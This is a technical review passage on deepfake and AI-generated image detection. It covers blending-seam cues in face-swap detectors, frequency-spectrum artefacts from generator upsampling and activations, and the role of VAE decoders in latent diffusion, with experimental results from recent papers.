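Both of these methods teach a network to look for seams. Most other detectors train on actual deepfakes and learn from those examples which marks are useful. Researchers usually train them on 720 original videos from FaceForensics++ and the 2,880 fakes made from those videos, generally in the lightly compressed version.

Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World*, describe these fakes as outdated graphics-based and early GAN forgeries with some obvious blending traces. They consider the set clearly insufficient for detecting faces generated entirely by a diffusion model.

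Detectors trained on it nevertheless do well on many newer face swaps. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the pairing of every fake with its original. Both videos show the same room, light and camera, so the network cannot separate real from fake by scene and has to rely on traces of the manipulation, though pairing does not determine which traces it will use.

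The same group proposed an answer in May 2026. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues argue that leading single-frame detectors work mainly by finding low-level traces of pasting. They argue that implausible facial features matter much less, as do neural fingerprints, the traces that a generator network leaves in its output. The group tested four detectors trained on FaceForensics++ (GenD, ForAda, Effort and FS-VFM), all of which adapt large pretrained image encoders.

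### Scoring self-blended faces

In one experiment, the group replaced all the fakes in nine deepfake datasets with self-blended versions of the real faces. These images contain no generated content, so a detector that relied only on neural fingerprints should have an AUROC near 50%. GenD averaged 97.6%, ForAda 97.4% and FS-VFM 90.6%, although none had seen self-blended images in training. ForAda's result is less surprising, because its designers trained part of it to find blending traces. GenD has no such component, so its score is better evidence for the hypothesis.

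These figures do not show how many self-blended faces score above the decision threshold and become false alarms. Self-blended images also contain shifted features and differences in colour and sharpness, so the detectors may be responding to something other than the seam.

In 2022, however, Shiohara and Yamasaki trained an EfficientNet classifier on FaceForensics++ fakes and plotted its internal features. Self-blended images fell among the real faces. Later results may differ because newer encoders pick up finer traces, or because the plot hid a difference that a score would reveal. Either way, training on FaceForensics++ does not guarantee a strong response to self-blended faces.

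### Teaching a detector that blending is harmless

The group then changed the training labels. They started with the 720 real and 2,880 fake videos and a pretrained encoder from Meta, and added 720 self-blended samples. They labelled these samples fake in one version and real in another, which teaches the network that a seam is not a sign of forgery. They repeated both versions with Poisson blending and with Laplacian blending, which splits images into coarse and fine detail and gives coarse detail a wider transition. The table shows the mean AUROC over 15 datasets.

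| Added to FaceForensics++ | Alpha blending | Poisson blending | Laplacian blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-blended images labelled real | 82.8% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Self-blended images labelled fake | 91.1% | 89.7% | 89.3% |

With alpha blending, the "real" label lowered performance by 6.5 points. Validation scores also fell when the group repeated the experiment with two other encoders, CLIP and DINOv3, so the effect does not depend on one network. The AUROC fell only from 96.6% to 94.7% on FaceForensics++ itself, but from 72.1% to 58.8% on DeepSpeak v2, a dataset from 2025. The network apparently relied more on the seam to recognise unfamiliar forgeries, and could recognise familiar ones in other ways.

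The experiment shows that blending traces matter, but not that they are the main cue. A detector that relied only on them should have fallen towards 50%, but this one kept about five-sixths of its margin over guessing. Some of the remaining margin may still come from seams, because the network could have learned to ignore the seams in self-blended faces while still detecting joins between two different faces.

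The results for the other blending methods are mixed. In the test with substituted fakes, GenD scored 97.7% on Poisson-blended faces and 95.1% on Laplacian-blended ones, so it reacts to pasting in general. Poisson blending smooths the colour change at the edge but leaves differences in sharpness and geometry. Yet labelling Poisson-blended images real lowered performance by only 1.1 points, and doing the same with Laplacian-blended images lowered it by 2.0. Most likely, the network can learn to ignore one type of join while still using another, and the joins in the 15 datasets resemble alpha blending most closely.

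As a control, these smaller losses show that adding blended images labelled "real" does not by itself ruin training, so the larger loss with alpha blending is meaningful. Results on individual datasets are less consistent. On Celeb-DF-v2, AUROC rose from a baseline of 87.5% to 91.0% when Poisson-blended faces were labelled "real", and fell to 86.9% when they were labelled "fake". Both changes are the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

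### Brightness patches with hard and soft edges

For a test without generated content, the group took faces from 178 real videos, brightened them by 0% to 100%, and pasted them back into the same frames. The comparison class included frames brightened as a whole, so that brightness alone would not distinguish the classes. The pasted faces had hard edges in one set and edges softened with a Gaussian blur in the other.

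With a hard edge and 10% extra brightness, GenD's AUROC was already above 96%. Effort and ForAda were near 80% at that brightness, and both reached about 98% at 20% extra brightness. With a soft edge, GenD needed about 60% extra brightness to do as well. FS-VFM levelled off near 75% with either edge, even when the face was twice as bright.

The hard-edged patch has a mask containing only 0 and 1, so no pixel is a mixture, as strict alpha blending would require, and the detectors are responding to a sudden step in brightness. The soft-edged patch has mixed pixels but no dip in noise, because both layers come from the same photograph. If δ is the added brightness, the blended pixel is (1 + δM) · I, so the noise changes smoothly along with the brightness. The test therefore shows that a sharp outline around a face is a very strong cue for these detectors, but not how they respond to a soft seam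 between two images with different noise, which is closer to a careful face swap.

### Do these detectors use neural fingerprints?

Self-blended faces and brightness patches contain no neural fingerprints, so the high scores show that these detectors can rate an image as suspicious without fingerprints, though they may still use them when present. The detector trained to ignore blending still reached 94.7% on FaceForensics++, which suggests that it had learned other traces of the dataset's four forgery methods, possibly including fingerprints.

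Results for fully generated faces are better evidence that the detectors lack a general ability to detect such fingerprints. On these faces in RedFace, a 2025 dataset, GenD had an AUROC of 23.9%, Effort 29.7% and ForAda 30.4%. Scores below 50% mean that the detectors usually rated the generated faces as more authentic than the real photographs. On face swaps from the same dataset, GenD reached 99.6%. However, FaceForensics++ contains only images from old generators, so any fingerprints a network learned from it may not occur in newer images. Training on newer generators could give a different result.

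### Training without deepfakes

If seams provide much of the useful signal, a detector might not need deepfakes for training. The group tested this on five datasets by training the same encoder on each dataset's real faces, paired either with the dataset's own fakes or with self-blended images. The table shows the mean AUROC on the other datasets.

| Source of the real faces | Trained with the dataset's own fakes | Trained with self-blended images |
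|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| DeepSpeak v1 | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| FFIW | 81.5% | 91.7% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 67.6% | 90.0% |

Self-blended images gave much better results everywhere except on FaceForensics++. Yermakov and colleagues attribute the exception to the many blending traces in that dataset's fakes, from which a network already learns to find seams. Pairing could also explain part of the pattern. Every self-blended image has a perfectly matching original, a kind of pairing the group had found helpful in 2025, and FaceForensics++ already has such pairs.

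To train its own detector, BlenD, the group drew 25,000 real images from ScaleDF, which has many different sources, and made one self-blended fake from each. They adjusted only 106,000 of the encoder's 316 million parameters. BlenD reached a mean AUROC of 91.3% on 15 datasets of pasted faces, compared with 90.4% for GenD, 90.0% for FS-VFM and 81.2% for the original self-blending detector from 2022. The ten-point gain over the 2022 detector comes from a stronger encoder and a wider range of real faces. Using more than about 5,000 real images helped little.

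BlenD's lead over GenD is small and varies by dataset. On Celeb-DF++, which covers 22 generation methods, BlenD reached only 79.4% and GenD 89.9%. The group chose BlenD's final version by its performance on a validation set containing 4,474 deepfake videos, taken from other parts of four datasets that also appear in the tests. Shiohara and Yamasaki had used only real videos and self-blended images for this choice.

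Actual deepfakes can still add useful information. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Leave Deepfake Data Behind in Training Deepfake Detector?*, trained an EfficientNet on FaceForensics++ and averaged its AUROC over three other datasets. The average was 75.6% after training on deepfakes alone, 80.7% on blended real faces alone and 78.1% on a simple mixture of both.

They then trained the network with more detailed labels, which marked separately whether each image had blending traces, mismatched identities and generator traces. A self-blended face has only the first of these, a face pasted from another person has the first two, and a deepfake has all three. These labels, together with extra training steps that smoothed the transition between the types, raised the average to 85.5%. The deepfakes evidently contained useful information, but the network did not learn it from a simple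 fake label. In the 2026 experiments a simple mixture did work, raising the mean from 89.3% to 91.1%, so the difficulty probably depends on the network as well.

### Why FS-VFM reacts less

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection*, first trained their model, FS-VFM, on unlabelled real faces. They hid one whole facial region, such as the nose or the eyes, along with parts of the others, and trained the network to reconstruct what was missing. They also trained it to make its description of the masked face match its description of the complete one. The network learned to separate real from fake faces only after this training.

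To fill in a missing nose, the network has to learn how the parts of a real face fit together. This may lead it to give less weight to sharp outlines than encoders trained on general images do. No experiment has isolated this cause, and FS-VFM also differs from GenD in how it was adapted to deepfakes. FS-VFM is less sensitive to seams but not immune to them, as its 90.6% on self-blended faces shows.

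The difference is useful when the two types of detector work together. Averaging the probabilities from BlenD and FS-VFM gave a mean AUROC of 94.0%, compared with 91.3% and 90.0% separately. Yermakov and colleagues take this as a sign that the two rely on different marks. That is only part of the explanation, because averaging any two reasonably good detectors cancels some of their individual errors. BlenD and GenD together reached 93.1%, although both react strongly to seams. Adding GenD to the pair of BlenD and FS-VFM left the mean at 94.0%.

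### Fakes without a seam

Seam detectors have little to detect when a tool regenerates the whole frame. On DeepSpeak v2, the average AUROC of six detectors was 89.8% for the lip-sync tool Diff2Lip and 80.7% for the face-swapping tool FaceFusion, both of which paste a generated region back into the frame. It was between 60.9% and 69.7% for LivePortrait, MEMO and HelloMeme, which have no explicit pasting step. Diff2Lip uses a diffusion model, so using diffusion does not in itself make a fake hard to detect.

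Separate tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, show a similar pattern for face swaps. Their detectors were 93.7% accurate on DeepFaceLab, which generates only the face region, but 81.8% accurate on SimSwap and 79.3% on FaceDancer, which they describe as generating face and background together. But accuracy on wholly generated faces was between 91.3% and 95.6%, so detectors can find other marks when there is no seam. Most of these figures appear to be the share of fakes caught, with no real photographs in the test, so they don't measure false alarms.

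### Harmless edits that look like seams

A seam is evidence that part of an image was made or edited separately from the rest, but the cause may be innocent. Phone apps brighten faces, smooth skin and enlarge eyes, often without touching the background. Yang and colleagues applied such edits to real and fake faces and measured how often a ResNet50 classifier misjudged them. It called 27.1% of the unedited real faces fake. Heavy skin smoothing raised this rate to 39.3%, heavy eye enlargement to 33.6%, and heavy face brightening only to 28.6%. Brightening mainly affected the fakes, raising the share that the classifier took for real from 21.7% to 35.0%.

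Whether skin smoothing causes more false alarms or more missed deepfakes also depends on the network. In *Deceptive Beauty*, Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025) trained two older networks on Celeb-DF and applied a skin-smoothing filter to the test images. At the strongest setting, AlexNet's false-alarm rate on real faces rose from 22.4% to 57.0%. VGG19's fell from 30.2% to 25.0%, but the share of deepfakes it missed rose from 30.1% to 48.4%. Both networks were weak even on unfiltered images, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current detectors.

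The effect was much stronger for face morphs, which combine photographs of two people so that both can use the same identity document. VGG19 wrongly rejected 18.1% of genuine portraits before filtering, 90.0% after the mildest smoothing and all of them at every stronger setting. This may be partly because skin-smoothing filters lower noise, as many morphing tools do when they average two aligned faces. Averaging lowers noise across the whole face, just as blending lowers it along a seam. The rates are rough because the dataset contains portraits of only 102 people.

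## Upsampling and its mark on the frequency spectrum

Most generators build a large picture from a small grid of numbers, and this leaves a mark even on fully synthetic images, which have no seam. StyleGAN, for example, starts from a 4 × 4 grid and doubles its width and height eight times to reach 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

Generators work this way partly to save computation, since a layer on the full-size grid has to process 65,536 times as many positions as one on the 4 × 4 grid. Small grids also help to keep the picture coherent. The basic operation in most generators is convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The set of weights, called the filter, often covers only 3 × 3 positions. That is more than half of the 4 × 4 grid, so a single layer there can coordinate distant parts of the picture, but on the final grid it is enough only for fine detail.

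Each doubling of width and height turns one position into four, three of which have no value at first. The artefact in the frequency spectrum depends on how the generator fills them.

### Why inserted zeros repeat the spectrum

The simplest method puts zeros in the gaps and relies on a later convolution to replace them. For a single row of N values x(n), the longer row x′ has x′(2n) = x(n) and x′(2n + 1) = 0. Its Fourier transform is

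X′(k) = Σₘ x′(m) · e^(−2πikm/2N) = Σₙ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N)

because all the terms with odd m are zero. The sum on the right is X(k), the transform of the short row. But k now runs from 0 to 2N − 1, and adding N to k multiplies each term by e^(−2πin), which equals 1. Therefore X′(k + N) = X′(k), and the whole spectrum of the short row appears twice.

Take the row [1, 3, 2, 4]. Its transform is (10, −1+i, −4, −1−i). Zero insertion gives [1, 0, 3, 0, 2, 0, 4, 0], with the transform

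(10, −1+i, −4, −1−i, 10, −1+i, −4, −1−i)

The entry for k = 0 is the sum of the row, which is proportional to its average. The entry for k = 4 measures the fastest pattern that eight values can hold, which alternates from each value to the next. Both entries are 10, so the highest frequency is as strong as the average, whereas in a photograph it would be one of the weakest.

Nearest-neighbour filling copies each value into the gap beside it, giving [1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2, 4, 4]. Inserting zeros and then applying the filter [1, 1] produces the same result. This filter multiplies the strength of frequency k by 2 · cos(πk/8), which is 2 at k = 0 and 0 at k = 4. Linear interpolation fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours, which suppresses high frequencies more strongly. The table shows the size of each entry in the spectrum, treating the row as if it repeated.

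| Cycles per row (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros inserted | 10 | 1.41 | 4 | 1.41 | 10 |
| Nearest neighbour | 20 | 2.61 | 5.66 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Linear interpolation | 20 | 2.41 | 4 | 0.41 | 0 |

The original four values cannot contain frequencies above k = 2, so the enlargement creates everything at k = 3 and k = 4. Nearest-neighbour filling completely removes the component at k = 4, but it leaves a copy of the k = 1 component at k = 3, with about 40% of its strength.

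In real images, the importance of these copies depends on how strong they are compared with the fine detail in a photograph. For example, a horizontal wave with 0.05 cycles per pixel in the enlarged image has a copy at 0.45 cycles per pixel. If photographs follow the power law with α = 2, they have about 1.2% as much energy at 0.45 as at 0.05. The copy has 100% of the wave's energy after zero insertion, 2.5% after nearest-neighbour filling and 0.06% after linear interpolation. Zero insertion therefore leaves far too much fine detail, nearest-neighbour filling about twice the natural amount, and linear interpolation about a twentieth of it. Later convolutions can correct these errors, and much of the research since 2016 concerns whether they do.

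### Checkerboards in early generated images

The first clear account, *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), described a visible checkerboard pattern in images from generators that enlarge their grids by transposed convolution, which inserts zeros and applies a learned filter in a single step.

Suppose the filter has three weights, all equal to 1, and every input value is also 1. After zero insertion, the filter covers alternately one and two of the original values, so the output is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, and some pixels receive four times as much as others. A filter with four weights always covers two original values, which gives an even output of 2, 2, 2, 2. But training changes the weights, and the output then stays even in flat areas only if the weights in odd positions add up to the same total as those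 in even positions, which ordinary training does not enforce. Odena and colleagues found that generators with four-weight-wide filters still produced checkerboards, though milder ones.

They then trained GANs that differed only in their upsampling. With transposed convolution in the last two layers, the images had patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. With transposed convolution only in the last layer, just the two-pixel pattern remained. With nearest-neighbour filling followed by an ordinary convolution in every layer, they saw no pattern. Untrained generators with random weights already produced the checkerboards, so competition with the discriminator was not needed to create them. Networks that repaint a photograph in the style of an artwork also produced checkerboards, and the same change in upsampling removed them.

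The discriminator can also cause checkerboards. When its first layer skipped every second position, it gave neighbouring pixels uneven training signals, and a generator that did not otherwise tend to produce checkerboards produced strong ones. All of these results were judged by eye, so weaker patterns may have remained unnoticed.

### Spectra as evidence, 2019 and 2020

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) proved in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* that upsampling by inserting zeros repeats an image's spectrum, and they looked for this repetition in generated images. Doubling the width and height this way produces four copies of the spectrum. One stays in the normal place, and the others are centred at the highest horizontal frequency, the highest vertical frequency and both. The centre of a photograph's spectrum is very bright, so each displaced copy adds a bright spot.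 The spot at both highest frequencies corresponds to a checkerboard of single pixels.

An earlier doubling leaves spots closer to the centre of the spectrum because later doublings stretch its pattern. For example, a pattern that repeats every two pixels on a 128-pixel grid repeats every four pixels after enlargement to 256. When zero frequency is at the centre, a four-pixel pattern produces spots at one quarter and three quarters of the spectrum's width and height. Zhang and colleagues found spots at these positions in the spectrum of a face made by a generator with two upsampling steps.

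The main experiments used CycleGAN, which converts one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. Each classifier was trained on one category of images and tested on all 14. When trained on horse images, a classifier given pixels averaged 81.2% accuracy and one given spectra averaged 92.9%. The spectrum classifier probably did better because the upsampling pattern stays the same when the subject changes.

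They also trained a classifier without any CycleGAN images. Their program, AutoGAN, passed real photographs through a generator with the same design as CycleGAN's, trained to reproduce its input. The classifier then learned to distinguish the spectra of the originals from those of the copies. Its average accuracy on CycleGAN images ranged from 49.1% when it was trained on photographs of building façades to 96.1% when it was trained on a large, general set of photographs.

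The upsampling method strongly affected detection accuracy. A spectrum classifier trained on images from generators with transposed convolution was 93.1% accurate on such images, but 54.0% accurate when the generators used nearest-neighbour upsampling instead. Training on both types gave accuracies of 93.4% and 96.5%, respectively. A classifier trained on CycleGAN was 100% accurate on StarGAN, which also has two transposed convolutions, but 50.3% accurate on GauGAN, which has five nearest-neighbour steps.

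Dzanic and colleagues reported in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) that the radial power spectrum of generated images stayed roughly constant at the highest frequencies, whereas that of real images continued to fall. To find the cause, Durall, Keuper and Keuper isolated a single upsampling step in *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), using a small autoencoder that halved the size of a photograph and then restored it. Transposed convolution added a large amount of high-frequency energy, while interpolation followed by convolution left too little. These results agree with the calculation above for zero insertion and linear interpolation.

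Durall and colleagues then tested whether the filters after upsampling could correct the error. They added a penalty for any difference between the output's radial spectrum and the average for real images. Even with a heavy penalty, neither one nor three layers of 3 × 3 filters could remove the distortion. Three layers of 5 × 5 filters reduced it greatly. With these larger filters and the penalty, four types of GAN produced faces whose radial spectra matched those of real faces.

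Without the correction, a standard classifier trained only on the radial spectra of high-resolution faces identified fakes with 100% accuracy, even with a data set of just 20 images. The real faces came from two photograph collections and the fakes from two websites, so differences in image processing may have contributed to the perfect score. On face-swapped videos from part of FaceForensics++, accuracy was 85% for single frames and 90% for whole videos. The lower scores are unsurprising because only the inner face is generated in these videos.

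Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, 2020) computed the DCT of each whole image and averaged the spectra over 10,000 images at a time. The averaged spectra of StyleGAN faces had a grid of bright points that those of real faces lacked. Images from four GANs trained on photographs of dogs often had a similar grid in their spectra, although some of these GANs used interpolation instead of transposed convolution.

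To test whether upsampling caused the grid, the team trained StyleGAN three times on pictures of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling filter. The standard bilinear filter smooths with the weights [1, 2, 1], and the binomial filter smooths more strongly with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. Stronger smoothing made the grid fainter. The team then trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, to tell real bedroom pictures from generated ones.

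| Upsampling in StyleGAN | Accuracy from pixels | Accuracy from DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.77% | 98.24% |
| Bilinear | 62.13% | 85.96% |
| Binomial | 52.64% | 84.20% |

The DCT classifier did best on the crudest upsampling, as the explanation predicts. The small drop from bilinear to binomial is more surprising, because the binomial spectrum looked much cleaner. The classifier's weights still formed a grid, so some of the pattern had survived. These images were 256 pixels wide, and 1,024-pixel StyleGAN faces need two more doublings. On those faces, the linear classifier reached 100% accuracy with the DCT and 75.78% with pixels.

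Frank and colleagues expected their detection method to remain usable because GANs have to map a small grid to a large one. They had tried to train GANs to produce realistic spectra, using a DCT penalty or a second discriminator, and failed. However, Durall and colleagues had succeeded with a radial penalty and larger filters.

### An objection about the last upsampling step

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, questioned whether excess high-frequency energy was inherent to CNN-based image generators. They suspected the last upsampling step, because the smaller grid before it cannot hold the highest frequencies of the final image. They changed that step in three GANs that generate 128-pixel faces (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP), keeping the training method and the rest of the network the same.

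One study ran 39 experiments that combined zero insertion, nearest-neighbour interpolation or bilinear interpolation with different numbers and sizes of filters. All 15 experiments with zero insertion produced distorted spectra at the highest frequencies, even with 7 × 7 filters. Of the 24 experiments with interpolation, 22 avoided the distortion. Image quality, measured by FID, was about the same in all of them.

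They then tested Dzanic and colleagues' detector, which uses three features of the high-frequency curve and had a reported accuracy of up to 99.2%. After training on images from the unmodified GANs, it failed to recognise images from the versions with interpolation, even with five times as much training data. According to Roy and Minu (2026), in *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, another group later repeated the test on eight architectures and got the same result.

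This is strong evidence that the high-frequency excess comes from one design choice, which developers can easily change. It is weaker evidence about upsampling marks in general. Chandrasegaran and colleagues compared radial curves by eye, and such curves can hide isolated spots. Changing the last step also leaves any lower-frequency patterns that the earlier steps produce. The StyleGAN versions that Frank and colleagues trained used interpolation throughout, and a linear classifier still identified the images they generated with at least 84% accuracy.

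The results also differ from the autoencoder test by Durall and colleagues, in which interpolation left too little fine detail. The difference may arise because their autoencoder was trained to minimise mean squared error, which favours blurred output where fine detail is uncertain, whereas a GAN's discriminator can penalise blur.

### Spectra of diffusion models

Diffusion models do not all produce the same spectrum. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022), Corvi and colleagues applied the procedure for estimating a camera's PRNU to generators. They averaged the residuals of 1,000 images from each model and took the Fourier transform, which shows any pattern the images share. The spectra of all the GANs they tested had strong peaks, as did those of the diffusion models GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion.

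Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion upsample the image with a VAE decoder, and GLIDE uses a separate upsampling model, so their peaks are consistent with the upsampling explanation. The study also included ADM, which works on full-size images, and DALL·E 2, but it does not list either among the models with such peaks. DALL·E 2 upsamples its images in two stages, so upsampling does not always leave a strong pattern.

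A follow-up by the same group, *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023), confirmed the patterns in diffusion models and in VQ-GAN, which builds images from a learned codebook. It also found that real and generated images differ in how their energy is spread across middle and high frequencies and across directions.

Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, compared five GANs with five diffusion models. All ten were trained on the same bedroom photographs, so differences in subject could not explain differences in the spectra. The diffusion images generally lacked the grid found in GAN images. They also contained too little high-frequency energy, whereas many early GANs produced too much.

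Ricker and colleagues attribute this shortage to the training objective. A diffusion model's training loss averages the error of its noise estimates over many noise levels. Fine detail has little energy, so the noise hides it at all but the lowest noise levels. Errors in fine detail therefore contribute little to the loss, and training does little to correct them.

The missing grid made diffusion images harder for GAN detectors to catch. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of real photographs, the best existing GAN detector caught 99.7% of the GAN images but only 25.7% of the diffusion images. But detectors trained on diffusion images recognised them almost perfectly, so these images do contain other marks.

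Measurements of the same model can also disagree. *DiffusionFace* (2024) averaged the spectra of 3,000 faces from each of several diffusion methods. Latent diffusion, inpainting and face swapping left visible artefacts, and three models that work directly on pixels deviated from real images at high frequencies. Faces that Stable Diffusion had made from text were among the closest to real ones, although Corvi and colleagues had found strong peaks in Stable Diffusion images. The method may explain the difference. Averaging whole images preserves the strong spectrum of the faces, which can hide weak peaks, whereas averaging residuals removes most of it.

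Hu, Hong and colleagues (2026) also found in *S2F-Net* that the average DCT of diffusion images lacks the high-frequency clusters of GANs, and concluded that detectors built on fixed frequency patterns are becoming less effective. The spectra of diffusion images still contain some signal, though. Roy and Minu trained a network on the spectra of images from Midjourney v6, DALL·E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion, and reached about 85% accuracy, well above guessing but far from the perfect scores on early GANs.

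### Spectral tail uplift

These results raise the question of whether any feature of the spectrum is common to all types of generator. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, propose one. In real images, the radial curve falls all the way to the highest frequency. In generated images it falls, reaches a minimum and then rises slightly at the very end. They named this rise spectral tail uplift and measured it as

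Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ)

The frequency ρ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest frequency, and the plots start at 0.7. The minimum is taken over all frequencies from a chosen starting point ρ₀ to 1. If the curve falls throughout that range, the minimum is at ρ = 1 and Δ is zero. A Δ of 0.12 means that the energy at ρ = 1 is about 32% above the minimum.

Unlike the excess found in 2019, the uplift can occur without the spectrum being too strong overall. Some generators produce more high-frequency energy than photographs have and some produce less, but Li and colleagues found the final rise in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, and in photographs rebuilt by several VAEs. They found essentially none in real images. Many of these generators do not use zero insertion in their last step, so Chandrasegaran and colleagues' explanation does not cover them.

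Li and colleagues attribute the uplift to activation functions. These are simple nonlinear functions that a network applies to each value separately, usually after a convolution. A convolution can strengthen or weaken the frequencies in its input, but it cannot create new ones. A nonlinear function can. The square of a wave, for example, contains a wave of twice the frequency:

cos²(Mt) = ½ + ½ · cos(2Mt)

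Their first theorem generalises this. Suppose that a signal's highest frequency is M, with Fourier coefficient x̂_M, and that the activation is a polynomial of degree d with leading coefficient a_d. The highest frequency after the activation is then dM, and its coefficient is

a_d · (x̂_M)^d

The proof uses the fact that multiplying waves adds their frequencies. A product of d waves reaches dM only if each of them has frequency M, so exactly one term has frequency dM and no other term can cancel it. In the example, the wave has coefficient ½ at M, and its square has coefficient ¼ at 2M.

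The second theorem follows a single wave of amplitude A and frequency k₀ through several layers, each with a filter and an activation. With two layers and d = 2, the highest frequency is 4k₀ and its power is

|a₂|⁶ · (A/2)⁸ · |H₁(k₀)|⁸ · |H₂(2k₀)|⁴

where H₁ and H₂ are the factors by which the two filters multiply the frequencies in question. Doubling H₁ increases the power 256-fold, and doubling H₂ increases it 16-fold. The result therefore depends heavily on the filters. If A, a₂ and both factors equal 1, the power is 1/256, compared with 1/16 after one layer, so the new frequencies fade unless the filters amplify them.

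The theorems show that activations can create high frequencies, but they do not prove that generators must have an uplift. Li and colleagues describe them as an explanation of a mechanism, not a complete model. The theorems leave out attention, normalisation, upsampling and skip connections, and the activations in real generators are not polynomials. The theorems also treat the signal as continuous, whereas a pixel grid cannot represent frequencies above 0.5 cycles per pixel. Squaring a wave of 0.3 cycles per pixel produces one of 0.6, which appears on the grid as 0.4. New frequencies above the limit therefore fold back into the range below it, and the theorems do not explain why they should collect at the top of that range.

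### Testing activations and trained weights

The experiments are better evidence for the role of activations. Li and colleagues passed real photographs and pink noise through the VAE of Stable Diffusion. Pink noise is random noise whose spectrum falls like a photograph's and has no uplift of its own. The trained VAE produced a Δ of 0.12 with the noise and 0.14 with the photographs.

Next, they kept the trained weights but replaced every activation with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Δ fell to 0.01 for the noise and 0.00 for the photographs. Two other common activations, ReLU and LeakyReLU, produced a stronger uplift than the original. In a separate test, they kept the activations and replaced the trained weights with random ones, which reduced Δ to 0.04 for the noise and 0.06 for the photographs. Eight other VAEs and similar networks gave consistent results.

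All of these tests kept the upsampling steps, so upsampling alone did not produce the uplift in these networks. But both replacements also leave the network unable to reconstruct images properly, since a decoder trained with one activation function fails without it and a random network never learned the task. The tests therefore show that the uplift needs activations and mostly needs training as well. They do not show that harmonics accumulate from layer to layer as the second theorem describes, which would require measuring the spectrum after each layer of a working generator.

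### A detector trained on the tail

Li and colleagues used the uplift to train STAL, a detector that does not analyse spectra when in use. Its main part is a large pretrained image encoder that takes ordinary pixels as input. During training, a second network, the "teacher", takes the radial spectrum of the same image. One component of the teacher processes only the range from 0.7 to 1, and another processes the whole spectrum. Training encourages the image encoder to produce features similar to the teacher's. The teacher's influence falls to zero before training ends, and the finished detector does not contain it.

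STAL was trained on real photographs and reconstructed copies of them. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on real and fake images, averaged 97.0% across nine benchmarks, compared with 94.2% for the same encoder without the teacher. Most of the gain came from older generators. On ForenSynths, a collection of GAN images, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.7%. On the newer generators in EvalGEN and Synthbuster, where the baseline already exceeded 99%, it fell by 0.4 and 0.1 points.

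Further tests varied the part of the spectrum available to the tail component. The gain over the baseline was 2.8 points with the range from 0.7 to 1, and 2.1 points with only 0.9 to 1. The range from 0.6 to 0.9, which is as wide as the best one but leaves out the end of the spectrum, gained only 0.3 points, so the end clearly contains useful information. The encoder may not be using the uplift itself, though, since any other difference between real and generated images in that range would also help.

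Giving the spectrum directly to the finished detector resulted in 96.0%, one percentage point less than using it only for training. Direct spectral input may be more sensitive to later processing, although the uplift was still visible after JPEG compression at quality 60.

### What a generator's design predicts

Upsampling can leave spots in an image's frequency spectrum at multiples of one over the total enlargement. A generator that doubles its grid three times enlarges it eightfold, so spots can appear at ⅛, ¼, ⅜ and ½ cycles per pixel. Each additional doubling halves the spacing between possible spots. These positions apply to an image at its original size, because resizing moves the spots.

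Their strength and the shape of the radial curve are harder to predict because both depend on the trained filters and the training objective. The table gives the most likely pattern for five designs.

| Design of the generator | Bright spots | Energy at the highest frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution in the last step | Strong | Too high |
| Interpolation, then small filters trained on squared error | Weaker | Too low |
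| Interpolation, then filters trained as part of a GAN | Weaker, often still measurable | Usually close to photographs |
| Diffusion directly on the full-size image | Usually absent | Somewhat too low |
| Diffusion on a small grid, then a VAE decoder | Often present | Varies, with a small final rise |

Spots at the predicted positions in the frequency spectrum are good evidence that an image was enlarged, though ordinary resizing software can also leave regular patterns. The absence of spots is less informative, because the image could be a photograph or could come from a diffusion model that never enlarged its picture or a generator with good interpolation filters.

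Training images also affect the spectrum. Corvi and colleagues found in 2023 that if a model's training set lacks variety, its biases can carry over into the generated images. Two generators with identical layers can therefore produce images with different spectra if one was trained on a less varied set.

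## The decoder in latent diffusion models

In a latent diffusion model, the VAE decoder produces the final image from a small grid of numbers. The diffusion model works only on this grid, so the finest detail in the image depends mostly on the decoder. Several generators can share one decoder, and some detectors respond more strongly to the decoder's artifacts than to generated content.

### From image to latent grid and back

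The encoder turns an image of H × W pixels into a grid of H/f × W/f cells, each containing c numbers. In the original Stable Diffusion, f is 8 and c is 4, so four numbers represent the 192 colour values of an 8 × 8 pixel block. Most later systems kept a similar eightfold design, according to *DA-VAE* (Cai, You and colleagues, 2026). Some newer autoencoders shrink the image 16 or 32 times per side to save computation. Many diffusion models use attention, which compares every grid position with every other, so a grid with a quarter as many positions needs about a sixteenth of the attention computation.

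A smaller grid does not always mean heavier compression, because designers usually store more numbers in each cell.

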